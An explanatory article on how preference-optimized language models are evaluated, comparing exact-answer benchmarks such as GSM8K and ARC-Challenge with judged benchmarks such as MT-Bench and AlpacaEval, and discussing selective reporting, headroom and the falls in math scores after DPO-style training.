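# Reasoning Benchmarks and Judged Benchmarks for Evaluating Preference-Aligned Language Models

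## Preference training and the two ways of scoring its results

Developers train a preference-aligned language model on comparisons between replies, so that it writes more of what people (or a model standing in for people) prefer. They have two main ways to test whether the training helped. They can ask the model questions with known answers and count how many it gets right, or they can give it open-ended requests and have a second language model grade its replies. The two methods often give conflicting results for the same training run.

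### From raw text to preference pairs

Chat models are trained in several stages. In the first, pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in an enormous body of text. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Meta's Llama 3, which was pretrained on more than 15 trillion tokens.

The result, called a base model, continues text but does not reliably answer questions. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives an example from a Llama 3.1 base model. Given the words "The president of the united states in 2006 was", the model outputs George W. Bush, then continues with the governor of Florida, a deadline in an internet gambling law and a remark about the Gregorian calendar.

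The second stage is supervised fine-tuning, or SFT. Developers collect prompts with good replies and train the model to imitate the replies, still by predicting one token after another. SFT teaches the model to respond to a question with an answer. Tülu 3 405B, which has been through SFT and the later stages, completes the same sentence about 2006 with Bush's name and his dates in office, then stops.

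SFT only shows the model what to write, and nothing in its data marks one reply as worse than another. Preference optimization, which usually follows SFT, adds that information. Its data consist of preference pairs, each with a prompt, a reply that a human or a model preferred, and a reply that was rejected. The pair below is slightly condensed from Zeng and colleagues.

| Part of the pair | Symbol | Content |
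|---|---|---|
| Prompt | $x$ | A student asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment |
| Preferred reply | $y_w$ | Advice to acknowledge the delay politely and explain it, with a draft that apologizes and promises a new date |
| Rejected reply | $y_l$ | "Just say you were busy and didn't have time", since professors have to deal with it |

(The subscripts stand for "win" and "lose".) The rejected reply is rude but contains no factual error. Other pairs differ in correctness, but much of what models learn from preference data concerns manner, and Lambert describes the stage as largely about style, with a smaller gain in capabilities. He attributes the larger gains on checkable problems to reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a different kind of training that rewards the model for answers a program can confirm.

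### The DPO loss

The older way to use preference pairs was to train a separate reward model that predicts which reply people will like, and then to apply reinforcement learning so that the language model earns high rewards. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, showed that developers can skip the separate reward model and train on the pairs directly. Their method, DPO, first takes a ratio of two probabilities for any reply $y$:

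$$R(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}$$

It then minimizes this loss, which sets the ratio for the preferred reply against the ratio for the rejected one:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log \sigma\big(\beta \log R(y_w) - \beta \log R(y_l)\big)\Big]$$

The formulas look worse than they are. Their parts are:

- $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of preference pairs, and $\mathbb{E}$ means an average over them.
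- $\pi_\theta(y\mid x)$ is the probability that the model in training assigns to the whole reply $y$ after the prompt $x$. It is the product of the probabilities of the reply's tokens. The letter $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable parameters.
- $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)$ is the same probability under the reference model, a frozen copy that does not change during training. Normally it is the SFT model from which training began.
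- $\beta$ is a positive number that the developer chooses. In the derivation it sets the penalty for drifting away from the reference model.
- $\sigma$ is the logistic function, $\sigma(z)=1/(1+e^{-z})$, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Here its output is the probability, according to the model in training, that $y_w$ beats $y_l$.

The ratio $R(y)$ compares the probability of reply $y$ under the trained model with its probability before DPO. If $\log R(y_w)$ is positive, the preferred reply has become more likely.

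At the start of training, the model and the reference are identical, so both ratios equal 1, both logarithms equal 0, and the loss is $-\log \tfrac{1}{2}$, or about 0.69. For example, if $\beta = 0.1$ and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred reply by 2 and lowered that of the rejected reply by 3, the term in parentheses is $0.1 \times (2+3) = 0.5$. The logistic function maps this to 0.62, and the loss falls to about 0.47.

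Suppose instead that the log-probability of the preferred reply has fallen by 1 and that of the rejected reply by 6. The difference is again 5 and the loss 0.47. The DPO loss depends on the gap between the two replies, so training can reduce the loss while making both replies less likely. This will matter later in explaining falls in math scores.

Rafailov and colleagues show that the size of each update also depends on the pair, with larger updates for pairs that the model still ranks incorrectly and smaller ones for pairs that it already ranks correctly. When they removed this weighting from the loss, the model could degenerate.

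*SimPO* (Meng, Xia and Chen, 2024), one of many variants of DPO, drops the reference model. It scores each of the two replies by its average log-probability per token and requires the preferred reply's score to exceed the other's by a fixed margin.

### Exact-answer benchmarks

It is hard to measure whether DPO has improved a model, because a model can express one correct answer in many ways. In *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), who maintain a widely used program for running benchmarks, call this the Key Problem. The best automatic tools for deciding whether two sentences mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being tested.

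An exact-answer benchmark avoids the problem by using only questions whose correct answer a program can check. The two common scoring rules measure rather different things.

**Extracting a number from generated text.** *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a collection of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems, with about 7,500 for training and 1,000 for testing. Each problem takes two to eight steps of elementary arithmetic. In one, which *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022) reprints, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many clips in May, and the solver must find the total.

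The model writes out a solution: half of 48 is 24, and 48 plus 24 is 72, so the answer is 72. A short program then finds the final number in the reply and compares it with the stored answer. The benchmark score is the percentage of problems where the two match.

The program does not check the working, so solutions that reach the right number through faulty reasoning earn full credit. Cobbe and colleagues point out that some solutions do this. Yet writing out the working strongly affects whether the model reaches the right answer. When they trained a model with 6 billion parameters to give the answer alone, without intermediate steps, its score dropped from 20.6% to 5.2%. A GSM8K score therefore depends on the text the model writes, including its length and format, and on the program that extracts the answer. Strict matching accepts an answer only in the prescribed format, while flexible matching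 accepts it wherever the program can find it in the reply.

**Comparing the probabilities of fixed options.** Multiple-choice benchmarks often score a model without having it generate text. For example, the AI2 Reasoning Challenge, which Clark, Cowhey and colleagues (2018) released in *Think you have Solved Question Answering?*, includes a question about which property of a mineral someone can determine just by looking at it. The options are luster (the correct answer), mass, weight and hardness.

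The evaluator feeds the model the question followed by the first option, and records the probability that the model assigns to the option's tokens. The evaluator then does the same for the other three. If option $a$ consists of tokens $a_1, \dots, a_m$, its score is

$$\log P(a\mid x) = \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log P(a_i \mid x, a_1, \dots, a_{i-1}).$$

The option with the highest score counts as the model's answer. Nobody asks the model to reply, so there is no reply to read.

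Every extra token adds a negative number (or at best zero) to the sum, which tends to favor short options. A common remedy is to divide each sum by the option's length in bytes, which for plain English text is the number of characters. The following example applies this to the mineral question, with invented log-probabilities.

| Option | Log-probability | Length in bytes | Log-probability per byte |
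|---|---|---|---|
| luster | −4.2 | 6 | **−0.70** |
| mass | **−3.6** | 4 | −0.90 |
| weight | −5.4 | 6 | −0.90 |
| hardness | −6.4 | 8 | −0.80 |

Both columns show results for the same model. Its answer changes from "mass", which is wrong, under the raw sums to "luster", which is correct, after the division.

The layout of the prompt can matter even more. Biderman and colleagues tested several base models on the harder portion of this benchmark in two ways. In one, they scored the text of each option as a continuation of the question, as above. In the other, they listed the options in the prompt with letters and scored the letters. From the first layout to the second, Mixtral-8x7B's score rose from 56.7% to 81.3%, while Falcon-7B's fell from 40.2% to 25.9%, about the level of guessing. Reported scores on this benchmark therefore can't be compared without knowing which layout each report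 used.

This way of scoring remains in use. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (2026), a study of benchmarks for base models, computes the log-probability of every option in its multiple-choice tasks. Applied to a preference-trained model, this method ignores much of what preference optimization changes. A model that would have answered the mineral question in verse gets the same score as one that would have answered in one word, if both rank the four options alike.

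### Two benchmarks called ARC

The mineral question comes from a benchmark whose usual abbreviation is ARC, and this has caused some confusion, because there is another ARC.

The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of 7,787 science questions from school tests for American grades 3 to 9. Clark and colleagues put 2,590 of them into a Challenge Set, known as ARC-Challenge, because two simple programs both got them wrong. One program searched for matching sentences, and the other counted how often words occur together. The test portion of ARC-Challenge has 1,172 questions.

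*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) introduced the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now called ARC-AGI, as a set of colored-grid puzzles that contain no science or language. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, 3.3 on average, in which a hidden rule turns the first grid into the second. The test-taker must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid, and gets credit only if the output is exactly right. The grids measure up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colors, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper on the third version of the series.

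When an alignment paper reports a score on "ARC" and describes it as a test of abstract reasoning, the score usually comes from the school science questions, although the description fits the other ARC benchmark. If the evaluation has four answer options or 1,172 items, it is ARC-Challenge. A gain of two percentage points on grade-school science is not evidence that a model has become better at grasping unfamiliar rules.

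### Judged benchmarks

In a judged benchmark, a language model, called the judge, scores or compares replies to open-ended questions. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. One question first asks for an engaging travel blog post about a recent trip to Hawaii, with cultural experiences and must-see attractions. The second turn asks the model to rewrite the post so that every sentence starts with the letter A.

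The benchmark has no stored answers to compare replies with. In the usual procedure, the judge, originally GPT-4, receives the conversation and grading instructions and returns a rating from 1 to 10. The benchmark score is the average rating. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, the other two judged benchmarks relevant here, the judge compares each reply with a fixed baseline model's reply to the same prompt. The result is a win rate, the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model under test.

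An example from Zheng and colleagues shows why a judge is useful. They asked two models a multiple-choice question about what happens when the Federal Reserve buys bonds. LLaMA-13B, a base model, and Vicuna-13B, a version of it fine-tuned on conversations, both answered correctly that the money supply increases. When asked for three examples of how this affects daily life, LLaMA-13B repeated three times that the money supply would increase, while Vicuna-13B gave three short paragraphs on interest rates, inflation and employment. An exact-answer test that stopped after the first question would have rated the models equal, and few users would agree with that rating.

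The same example shows the weakness of the method. Vicuna-13B wrote that the bond purchases may push up the interest rates on mortgages and car loans. This is backwards, because when a central bank buys bonds, their price rises and interest rates tend to fall. GPT-4, acting as judge, correctly chose this reply as the better one but also called it "relevant and accurate".

### The difference lies in the scoring

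Surveys often treat exact-answer benchmarks, roughly, as tests of reasoning and judged benchmarks as tests of everything else. *DICE* (Shrivastava, 2025) places GSM8K under reasoning ability, and MT-Bench and AlpacaEval under alignment with human preferences.

A benchmark's scoring method is only a partial guide to its subject matter. MT-Bench has ten questions in each of eight categories: writing, roleplay, extraction, reasoning, math, coding, science and technology, and the humanities and social sciences. Math and reasoning therefore make up a quarter of its 80 questions. One math item gives the function $f(x) = 4x^3 - 9x - 14$ and asks for $f(2)$, then for an $x$ at which the function equals zero. Since $f(2) = 0$, the answer to the second part is 2. A program could check both answers, as one does for GSM8K, but MT-Bench has the judge score them.

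The Hawaii question combines the two. A few lines of code could check whether every sentence starts with A, but whether the post is engaging is a matter of judgment. The judge gives one rating for both. A model's average MT-Bench rating can therefore rise because the model has become better at algebra or because it writes livelier travel posts, and readers can't tell which from the average alone.

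## Choosing a benchmark that can register the claimed improvement

Since a single average can mix several abilities, an evaluator should decide what the training is supposed to have improved before picking a test for it. The choice takes four steps:

1. State the claim: people prefer the new replies, the answers are more often correct, or the model has lost nothing.
2. Find out what the preference labels rewarded.
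3. Check the headroom, meaning the room that a benchmark leaves for this particular model's score to move.
4. Fix the list of benchmarks before seeing any results.

None of this is difficult, yet published papers on preference methods regularly go wrong at one step or another.

### Each claim needs its own comparison

| Claim | Suitable test | Compare the trained model with |
|---|---|---|
| People prefer the new replies | A judged benchmark with prompts like those of the intended users | The starting model and rival methods |
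| Answers are more often correct | An exact-answer benchmark in the same subject | The starting model and rival methods |
| Nothing was lost | Exact-answer benchmarks on which the starting model did well | The starting model |

*Online Preference Alignment for Language Models via Count-based Exploration* (Bai, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents COPO, a method that builds on online DPO. In each round of online DPO, the model writes new replies, a labeller ranks them, and DPO trains the model on these rankings. COPO adds a bonus for replies unlike those the model has produced before.

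A 7-billion-parameter model initially scored 47.2% on GSM8K. It scored 47.0% after three rounds of COPO and 43.2% after three rounds of plain online DPO from the same starting point. The 3.8-percentage-point gap supports the claim that COPO preserved the model's arithmetic better than online DPO did, but not that COPO improved it.

Some claims fall outside all of these tests. Zheng and colleagues say that their work on MT-Bench emphasizes helpfulness and largely neglects safety, so a developer who claims to have made a model safer needs another benchmark.

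### The original case for judged benchmarks

Zheng and colleagues designed MT-Bench because the standard benchmarks of the time barely distinguished chat models from their base models, even though users strongly preferred the chat models. One of those benchmarks was MMLU, which has nearly 16,000 multiple-choice questions on academic and professional subjects.

To show the problem, they scored several models in Meta's LLaMA family on both benchmarks. These included Vicuna and Alpaca, which is a LLaMA model fine-tuned on instructions with sample answers.

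| Model | Fine-tuning data (tokens) | MMLU (%) | MT-Bench (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | none | 35.2 | 2.74 |
| LLaMA-13B | none | 47.0 | 2.61 |
| Alpaca-7B | 4.4 million | 40.1 | 4.54 |
| Alpaca-13B | 4.4 million | 48.1 | 4.53 |
| Vicuna-7B, selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 5.95 |
| Vicuna-7B, all conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 6.00 |
| Vicuna-13B, all conversations | 370 million | 52.1 | 6.39 |
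| GPT-3.5 | not given | 70.0 | 7.94 |
| GPT-4 | not given | 86.4 | 8.99 |

Training LLaMA-7B on the selected set of about 3,000 conversations more than doubled its MT-Bench rating, from 2.74 to 5.95, but changed its MMLU score by only about two points. An evaluator who used MMLU alone would have concluded that the training had little effect.

The table also shows the opposite case, which people cite less often. Vicuna-7B scores almost ten points higher on MMLU when trained on all the conversations than when trained on a selection of them, but its MT-Bench rating stays about the same. LLaMA-13B scores almost twelve points higher than LLaMA-7B on MMLU but slightly lower on MT-Bench. An evaluator who used only MT-Bench would have missed both improvements.

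Zheng and colleagues concluded that no single benchmark can determine a model's quality, and they recommended using both kinds of benchmark. They explained the first result by saying that a small set of good conversations quickly teaches a model a style that GPT-4 prefers.

Vicuna was trained with SFT, without preference pairs, so the table shows that the two kinds of score can diverge, but not how preference optimization affects either. The case also depends on GPT-4 being a fair stand-in for people. On MT-Bench, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with human experts 85% of the time, and the experts agreed with one another 81% of the time. That was a good result for 2023, although critics such as Feuer and colleagues have since objected that LLM judges weigh style above correctness.

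### What the preference labels rewarded

Preference optimization pushes a model toward the replies its labeller preferred, so the evaluator should find out who or what the labeller was. Many papers use prompts from UltraFeedback, a dataset of about 60,000 prompts with four replies each, which GPT-4 scored on four criteria. Others keep the prompts but generate replies with their own model and rank them with a small reward model. Bai and colleagues use PairRM, which has 0.4 billion parameters. Such a labeller may recognize a good solution to a math problem, but it isn't given the correct answer.

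In a hypothetical batch of 100 preference labels, each label compares two replies to a math problem. Both replies are correct in 60 pairs and both are wrong in 20, so the labeller's preferences in those 80 pairs don't separate correct answers from wrong ones and reflect only the working, tone or length. In the other 20 pairs, only one reply is correct. If the labeller picks it 14 times, then 14 pairs push the model toward correct answers and 6 push it away. The net effect on a GSM8K score could easily be small, and side effects of the other 80 pairs could outweigh it.

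Now suppose a program labels the pairs. It compares each final answer with the stored one, discards the 80 uninformative pairs, and marks the correct reply as preferred in the remaining 20. The labels now depend on whether the final answer is correct, which is also what GSM8K scores, so the exact-answer test directly measures whether training worked.

The link is tighter still in reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which section 1 mentioned. Let $c(x,y)$ equal 1 if the program finds the correct answer in reply $y$ to question $x$, and 0 if it doesn't. A model's expected score on an exact-answer benchmark is

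$$A(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x}\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)}\big[c(x,y)\big],$$

where the outer average runs over the test questions. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, the training maximizes this same expression over the training questions, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. The benchmark then measures the training objective itself on new questions.

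DPO on correctness-labelled pairs optimizes $A(\theta)$ only indirectly. Its loss can fall while the correct reply becomes less likely, so a lower loss does not guarantee a higher $A(\theta)$. But a developer who labels pairs by correctness wants more correct answers. If the exact-answer score does not rise, the method has failed at its intended task, and the developer cannot dismiss the result by saying that math was not the goal.

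The same reasoning applies to judged benchmarks. When GPT-4 supplies the labels and a later version of GPT-4 judges the outputs, as happens for some of the models discussed below, the win rate comes close to measuring the training objective directly, and it nearly repeats a measurement of the labeller's own preferences.

### The argument that exact-answer scores are beside the point

Because most preference data contain no check of correctness, several developers of preference methods conclude that exact-answer scores are of little use for judging their work. They argue that preference optimization aims to make replies more helpful and closer to what the user wanted. If nothing in the labels favors correct math, a change in a math score is a side effect and therefore poor evidence of whether the method achieved its aim.

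He, Yuan and Gu (2024) make the argument most explicitly in *Accelerated Preference Optimization for Large Language Model Alignment*. Their method, APO, runs DPO in rounds and, between rounds, pushes the model's parameters a bit further in the direction they just moved. The model writes all the training replies, and PairRM ranks them. Since "our model has never seen correct answers", they write, the ability to solve math questions is not directly related to the training objective. They therefore report, alongside the usual averages, an MT-Bench average without math, coding and reasoning, and an average over exact-answer benchmarks without GSM8K.

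Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) present FocalPO, a variant of DPO that gives less weight to pairs the model ranks incorrectly. They tested it on the Open LLM Leaderboard, a collection of six benchmarks that includes GSM8K, MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and noted a decline in math and knowledge after both DPO and FocalPO. They also call such benchmarks "somewhat unrelated to the specific goals of alignment".

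Bai and colleagues make a milder version of the point. Preference data concern how well a model follows instructions, they write, and so may not suit academic benchmarks such as ARC, which often require abstract reasoning or extensive factual knowledge. (They mean ARC-Challenge.)

An unchanged GSM8K score is not evidence against a method claimed only to make replies more agreeable, but these papers misuse that argument.

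*FocalPO* describes the leaderboard as unrelated to alignment after reporting lower scores, and applies that caveat only to those scores. The same paragraph credits the method with a higher leaderboard average than DPO and, for one of its two models, the best scores on truthfulness, reading comprehension and commonsense reasoning. If the leaderboard is unrelated to alignment, so are these gains. Liu and colleagues can count the leaderboard or discount it, but they have to treat the gains and losses the same way.

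Liu and colleagues' own definition of alignment further weakens their argument, because it lists helpfulness and truthfulness among the goals. If a user asks how much paint to buy, a wrong number is neither helpful nor truthful. Liu and colleagues also appeal to the "alignment tax", the loss of general ability that alignment training sometimes causes, but calling that loss a tax makes sense only if the lost ability was worth something.

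Bai and colleagues' paragraph on ARC has a similar problem. They first report better performance on academic benchmarks and no loss of reasoning accuracy, then warn that alignment might not suit some of those benchmarks. The warning wasn't needed, because COPO raised Llama-3-8B-Instruct's ARC-Challenge score from 60.8% to 64.7%. Online DPO raised it to 64.1%, so most of that gain isn't specific to COPO.

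He and colleagues deserve credit for printing the full averages next to the reduced ones and for listing math among their method's limitations. But their reason for leaving out GSM8K, that the model had not seen correct answers to such questions, also applies to the school science questions and MMLU, which they keep in the average.

The omission has a large effect on MT-Bench. The table below shows their figures after three rounds. The last column is calculated from the others, which is possible because each category has the same number of questions.

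| Model | All eight categories | Five categories kept | Math, coding and reasoning (implied) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 7.64 | 9.14 | 5.14 |
| Iterative DPO | 7.43 | 9.14 | 4.58 |
| APO | 7.53 | 9.57 | 4.13 |

APO gains 0.43 on average across the five categories but loses 0.11 across all eight. He and colleagues attribute the lower overall average mainly to saturation, saying the model was already near 10 in its strong categories and had little room to improve there. Saturation can explain a small gain but not a loss. The average fell because the rating on math, coding and reasoning dropped by about a point.

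The drop was measured on only thirty questions and the gain on the other fifty, so the exact size of each is uncertain. But a reader who saw only the five-category average would think APO was an unqualified success, while a user who wanted help with code might get worse answers.

### Target, check against loss, or irrelevant

Authors could avoid much of this confusion by stating in advance which of three purposes each exact-answer score serves.

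The score is a target if the developer claims that answers are now correct more often. It then has to rise, and if the developer claims superiority, it has to rise more than it does with rival methods. Saeidi, Verma and colleagues (2024) adopt this standard in *Triple Preference Optimization*. Their method trains on three replies per prompt, imitating the best one and applying a preference loss to the other two. They set out to improve both reasoning and instruction following, and they treat a model that scores below its own SFT checkpoint as a sign that the method is defective. Their metric for this is the difference in average accuracy over five tasks between the SFT model and the preference-trained one.

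This is the opposite of the view in *FocalPO*, and much easier to test. Saeidi and colleagues say in their abstract that DPO harms reasoning, but in their own experiments DPO raised a Llama model's GSM8K score from 28.5% to 32.9% with 5,000 training examples, and from 27.7% to 36.7% with 10,000. Whether DPO hurts math evidently depends on the starting model and the data, so it is worth measuring each time.

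A benchmark score can be used to check whether training has reduced the model's other abilities when the developer claims only that people prefer the new replies, but users will still rely on the model for other things. The evaluator sets the largest acceptable fall from the starting model's score before training begins. A larger fall counts against the method, and a rise earns no credit. This use suits most preference-trained chat models, because almost all of them are deployed where they may need to do arithmetic.

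Liu and colleagues' results for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model show what the check can catch. One of their comparison methods was KTO, which learns from replies marked individually as good or bad. The GSM8K score was 38.8% before preference optimization, 46.6% with KTO and 31.8% with DPO. On AlpacaEval the order reverses, with length-controlled win rates of 14.9% for KTO and 20.6% for DPO. So a developer choosing between these two models has a real trade-off to weigh, which the win rates alone would have hidden. (The KTO model was one that its own developers had released, so differences in training details may account for part of the gap.)

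Finally, a score can be irrelevant to a model's purpose. For example, a company that trains a model solely to suggest names for cafés can ignore GSM8K. An irrelevant benchmark should be left out of the results table, or at least out of every average, whether the score went up or down.

The developer's claim and the source of the preference labels usually determine the role of an exact-answer score. If a program labelled the pairs by correctness, the score is a target. If a judge or a reward model labelled them, the score is normally a check that training hasn't made the model worse at reasoning, but it is a target if the developer claims better reasoning. A developer who calls the score irrelevant needs a reason based on how people will use the model. The absence of math in the training data isn't enough, because users may still ask math questions.

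### Headroom

Even a benchmark in the right role can't show an improvement if its score can't change. Shrivastava describes the familiar version of this problem, saturation, in which most models score close to perfect and the benchmark no longer separates them. For example, on the five MT-Bench categories that He and colleagues kept, their starting model already averaged 9.14 out of 10, so perfect replies could have added only 0.86.

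Scores can also get stuck at the bottom. When Saeidi and colleagues trained on 5,000 examples, the SFT model had a win rate of 0 on Arena-Hard, and DPO and two of its variants, CPO and IPO, all stayed below 0.5%. On MT-Bench, the same SFT model scored 4.5 and the three preference-trained models scored between 5.4 and 5.6. Arena-Hard did not register this improvement because it compares every reply with one from GPT-4, and these models were too weak to win.

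Headroom therefore depends on both the model and the benchmark. GSM8K left plenty of headroom for the small open models in these papers, which date from 2023 and 2024. Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2 scored about 42%, and Llama-3-8B-Instruct about 76%. Small models have improved since, so an evaluator in 2026 should first run the starting model on the benchmark instead of relying on old scores.

GSM8K is a poor way to rank strong models, including the frontier models of 2026, but it can still reveal a training run that has gone badly wrong.

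MT-Bench scores were nearing the top of the scale even earlier. GPT-4 scored 8.99 in 2023, and Bai and colleagues list GPT-4 Turbo at 9.19 in their comparison table. In 2024, He and colleagues noted that ratings saturate quickly in some categories. A frontier model in 2026 starts so near the top that a difference of a tenth of a point is almost no evidence of improvement. A small model's overall average still has some room to rise, mostly in math, coding and reasoning, the categories that He and colleagues left out.

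A small chat model is likely to score near zero on ARC-AGI-2, the second version of the colored-grid puzzles, both before and after preference optimization. If an 8-billion-parameter model's score doesn't change after training on chat preferences, this probably shows only that the puzzles are hard. There is also little reason to expect such training to change the score. The strongest systems of 2026 solve much of the benchmark, so the room to measure further improvement in them is shrinking.

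### Fixing the list before seeing results

Once researchers have their results, they can easily find a favorable way to present them. There are 56 ways to choose five of MT-Bench's eight categories, and six leaderboard benchmarks allow 63 averages, counting each benchmark alone. He and colleagues gave a reason for their selection, and there is no need to suspect that they tried all the others. But even when the reasons are good, a reader can't tell whether someone made the selection before or after seeing the results.

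The model being evaluated can also vary, because APO produces a new one after every round. The third-round model had the best length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval, 31.73%, whereas the second-round model had the best leaderboard average, 67.02. By the third round, that average had fallen back to 65.76, almost exactly where it began, and GSM8K had dropped from 42.6% to 37.8%. Since no single model had both best results, the plan should specify which round counts or which rule will select it.

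Averages need the same care. The leaderboard averages in *FocalPO* are about four points higher than the means of the six columns beside them. For the Llama model before preference optimization, the table lists an average of 68.3, but the columns average 64.3. Perhaps one column uses a different scoring rule from the one used to compute the average. The starting model, DPO and FocalPO rank in the same order either way, but a plan that specified each metric would have avoided the confusion.

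Comparing the list with the training prompts is also worthwhile, because benchmark questions often leak into training data and inflate scores, as Shrivastava points out. UltraFeedback takes some of its prompts from TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common misconceptions, and TruthfulQA is one of the five benchmarks in He and colleagues' reduced average. Their model was trained on questions from the same source, though not on the official answers, so a gain on TruthfulQA is weaker evidence than a gain on questions that are new to the model.

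A usable plan can be short. Suppose a team wants to train an 8-billion-parameter chat model on PairRM-labelled pairs and claims only that people will prefer its replies. The team might choose Arena-Hard as its target, after checking that the starting model wins often enough for a change to register. It would use GSM8K to check for regressions, allowing a drop of at most two percentage points from the starting model, and leave out ARC-AGI-2. It would report results for the model from the final training round. If that model's win rate is six points higher and its GSM8K score is five points lower, the team can say that the judge prefers the new replies, but not that nothing was lost, because the GSM8K drop exceeds the limit it set.

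## Running exact-answer tests and explaining a fall in score

If a model's GSM8K score falls by five points after preference optimization, the model may have become worse at arithmetic, or it may solve the same problems as before but state the answers in a form that the scoring program doesn't recognize. These faults need different fixes, and a team can't tell from the score alone which one caused the drop.

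### Testing both models in the same way

The evaluator needs one score for the model before preference optimization, usually the SFT model, and one for the model after it. Everything else about the two tests should be the same.

1. Give both models the same prompt, with the same solved examples in the same order. The Open LLM Leaderboard puts five solved problems before each GSM8K question, while other set-ups use none.
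2. Treat the chat template alike. A chat template is the wrapping of special markers that shows a chat model where the user's message ends and its own reply begins. A model that learned with the template can behave oddly without it.
3. Fix the decoding, which is the rule for picking each next token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so repeated runs give nearly the same replies. The length limit should be high enough that neither model reaches it, because a reply that stops early has no final answer.
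4. Use one version of the test software and one rule for finding the answer.
5. Save every reply, and score the saved replies with both strict and flexible matching.

The last step costs almost nothing and answers the first question anyone should ask about a fall. For GSM8K, the program that Biderman and colleagues maintain can apply both rules. Its strict rule looks for a number after four hash marks, which is how the dataset's own solutions end. Its flexible rule takes the last number in the reply. Both make mistakes, as some possible replies to the problem about Natalia's clips show. (The correct answer is 72.)

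| End of the reply | Strict | Flexible |
|---|---|---|
| "#### 72" | correct | correct |
| "Natalia sold 72 clips altogether." | wrong | correct |
| "Natalia sold 72 clips over the 2 months." | wrong | wrong, because the rule picks the 2 |
| "#### 72", followed by an invented new problem whose answer is 15 | correct | wrong, because the rule picks the 15 |

The starting model needs its own test because a score copied from another paper may come from a different setup. Published GSM8K scores for Llama-3-8B-Instruct differ by almost ten points before any preference training. Meng and colleagues report 68.7% with the leaderboard's five examples and 78.5% with ZeroEval, a test suite that gives no examples. Liu and colleagues report 75.7%.

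The measured effect of training varies just as much. The rows below appear to cover only two trained models, both released by Meng and colleagues.

| Trained model | Test | Before (%) | After (%) | Change (pp) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues, five examples | 68.69 | 55.65 | −13.0 |
| SimPO | Meng and colleagues, no examples | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| SimPO | Liu and colleagues | 75.7 | 70.7 | −5.0 |
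| KTO | Meng and colleagues, five examples | 68.69 | 66.41 | −2.3 |
| KTO | Liu and colleagues | 75.7 | 77.5 | +1.8 |

Scores rose after KTO training in one group's tests and fell in the other's, although both groups say they followed the leaderboard's procedure. Naming the leaderboard is therefore not enough to describe how a test was run.

Multiple-choice scores have the same problem. On HellaSwag, where the model picks the most plausible continuation of a short description, Llama-3-8B-Instruct scores 78.6% in one of these papers and 58.7% in the other. Most of that gap probably comes from whether the evaluation divides each option's log-probability by its length.

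### What chat preferences have done to the scores

Meng and colleagues give the fullest set of results. They made two of their four starting models by SFT on UltraChat, a dataset of about 200,000 conversations. The other two were Instruct models already released by Mistral AI and Meta. They then trained each model on preferences between responses to general chat prompts from UltraFeedback. The table shows the change in each score from the starting model's, in percentage points calculated from their figures.

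| Starting model | Method | MMLU | ARC-Challenge | HellaSwag | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, SFT | DPO | −1.6 | +3.0 | +2.8 | −6.4 |
| Mistral 7B, SFT | SimPO | −0.9 | +4.4 | +2.8 | −5.9 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | DPO | +0.1 | +1.8 | +1.1 | −0.2 |
| Mistral 7B Instruct | SimPO | +0.1 | +3.3 | +1.2 | −5.2 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | DPO | −0.6 | +4.3 | +2.5 | −7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, SFT | SimPO | −0.9 | +5.0 | +1.7 | −14.8 |
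| Llama 3 8B Instruct | DPO | −0.2 | +3.0 | +2.2 | −18.9 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | SimPO | −1.4 | +1.8 | −0.2 | −18.0 |

MMLU scores change very little, usually downward. ARC-Challenge scores rise every time, and HellaSwag scores rise nearly every time. GSM8K scores fall every time, though once by a negligible amount.

Meng and colleagues tested seven more methods on the same four models. Of the 36 combinations of method and model, 29 lowered the GSM8K score. Six of the seven rises came from SLiC-HF, CPO and ORPO, whose loss functions all contain an SFT term, and the seventh came from KTO. No method raised the score of either Instruct model. Meng and colleagues describe ORPO as the exception to the falls, but it also lowered each Instruct model's score by about four points.

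The table fits a loss of math ability with knowledge intact, but it fits equally well with damage to written answers of any kind, because the benchmarks differ in format as well as subject. GSM8K is the only one of the leaderboard's six benchmarks on which the model has to write an answer. The leaderboard scores MMLU, ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag by comparing the probabilities of fixed options.

The MMLU results also favor that second reading. ZeroEval makes the model write out its answers to MMLU questions too. The SimPO model that fell 21 points on GSM8K also lost 6.8 points on this version of MMLU, so the decline wasn't confined to arithmetic. What appears to be the same model lost about half a point on the leaderboard version.

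Meng and colleagues hypothesize that the rises occur because the preference data contain prompts similar to ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag questions. Searching the training prompts for close matches to the test questions would be an easy way to check this.

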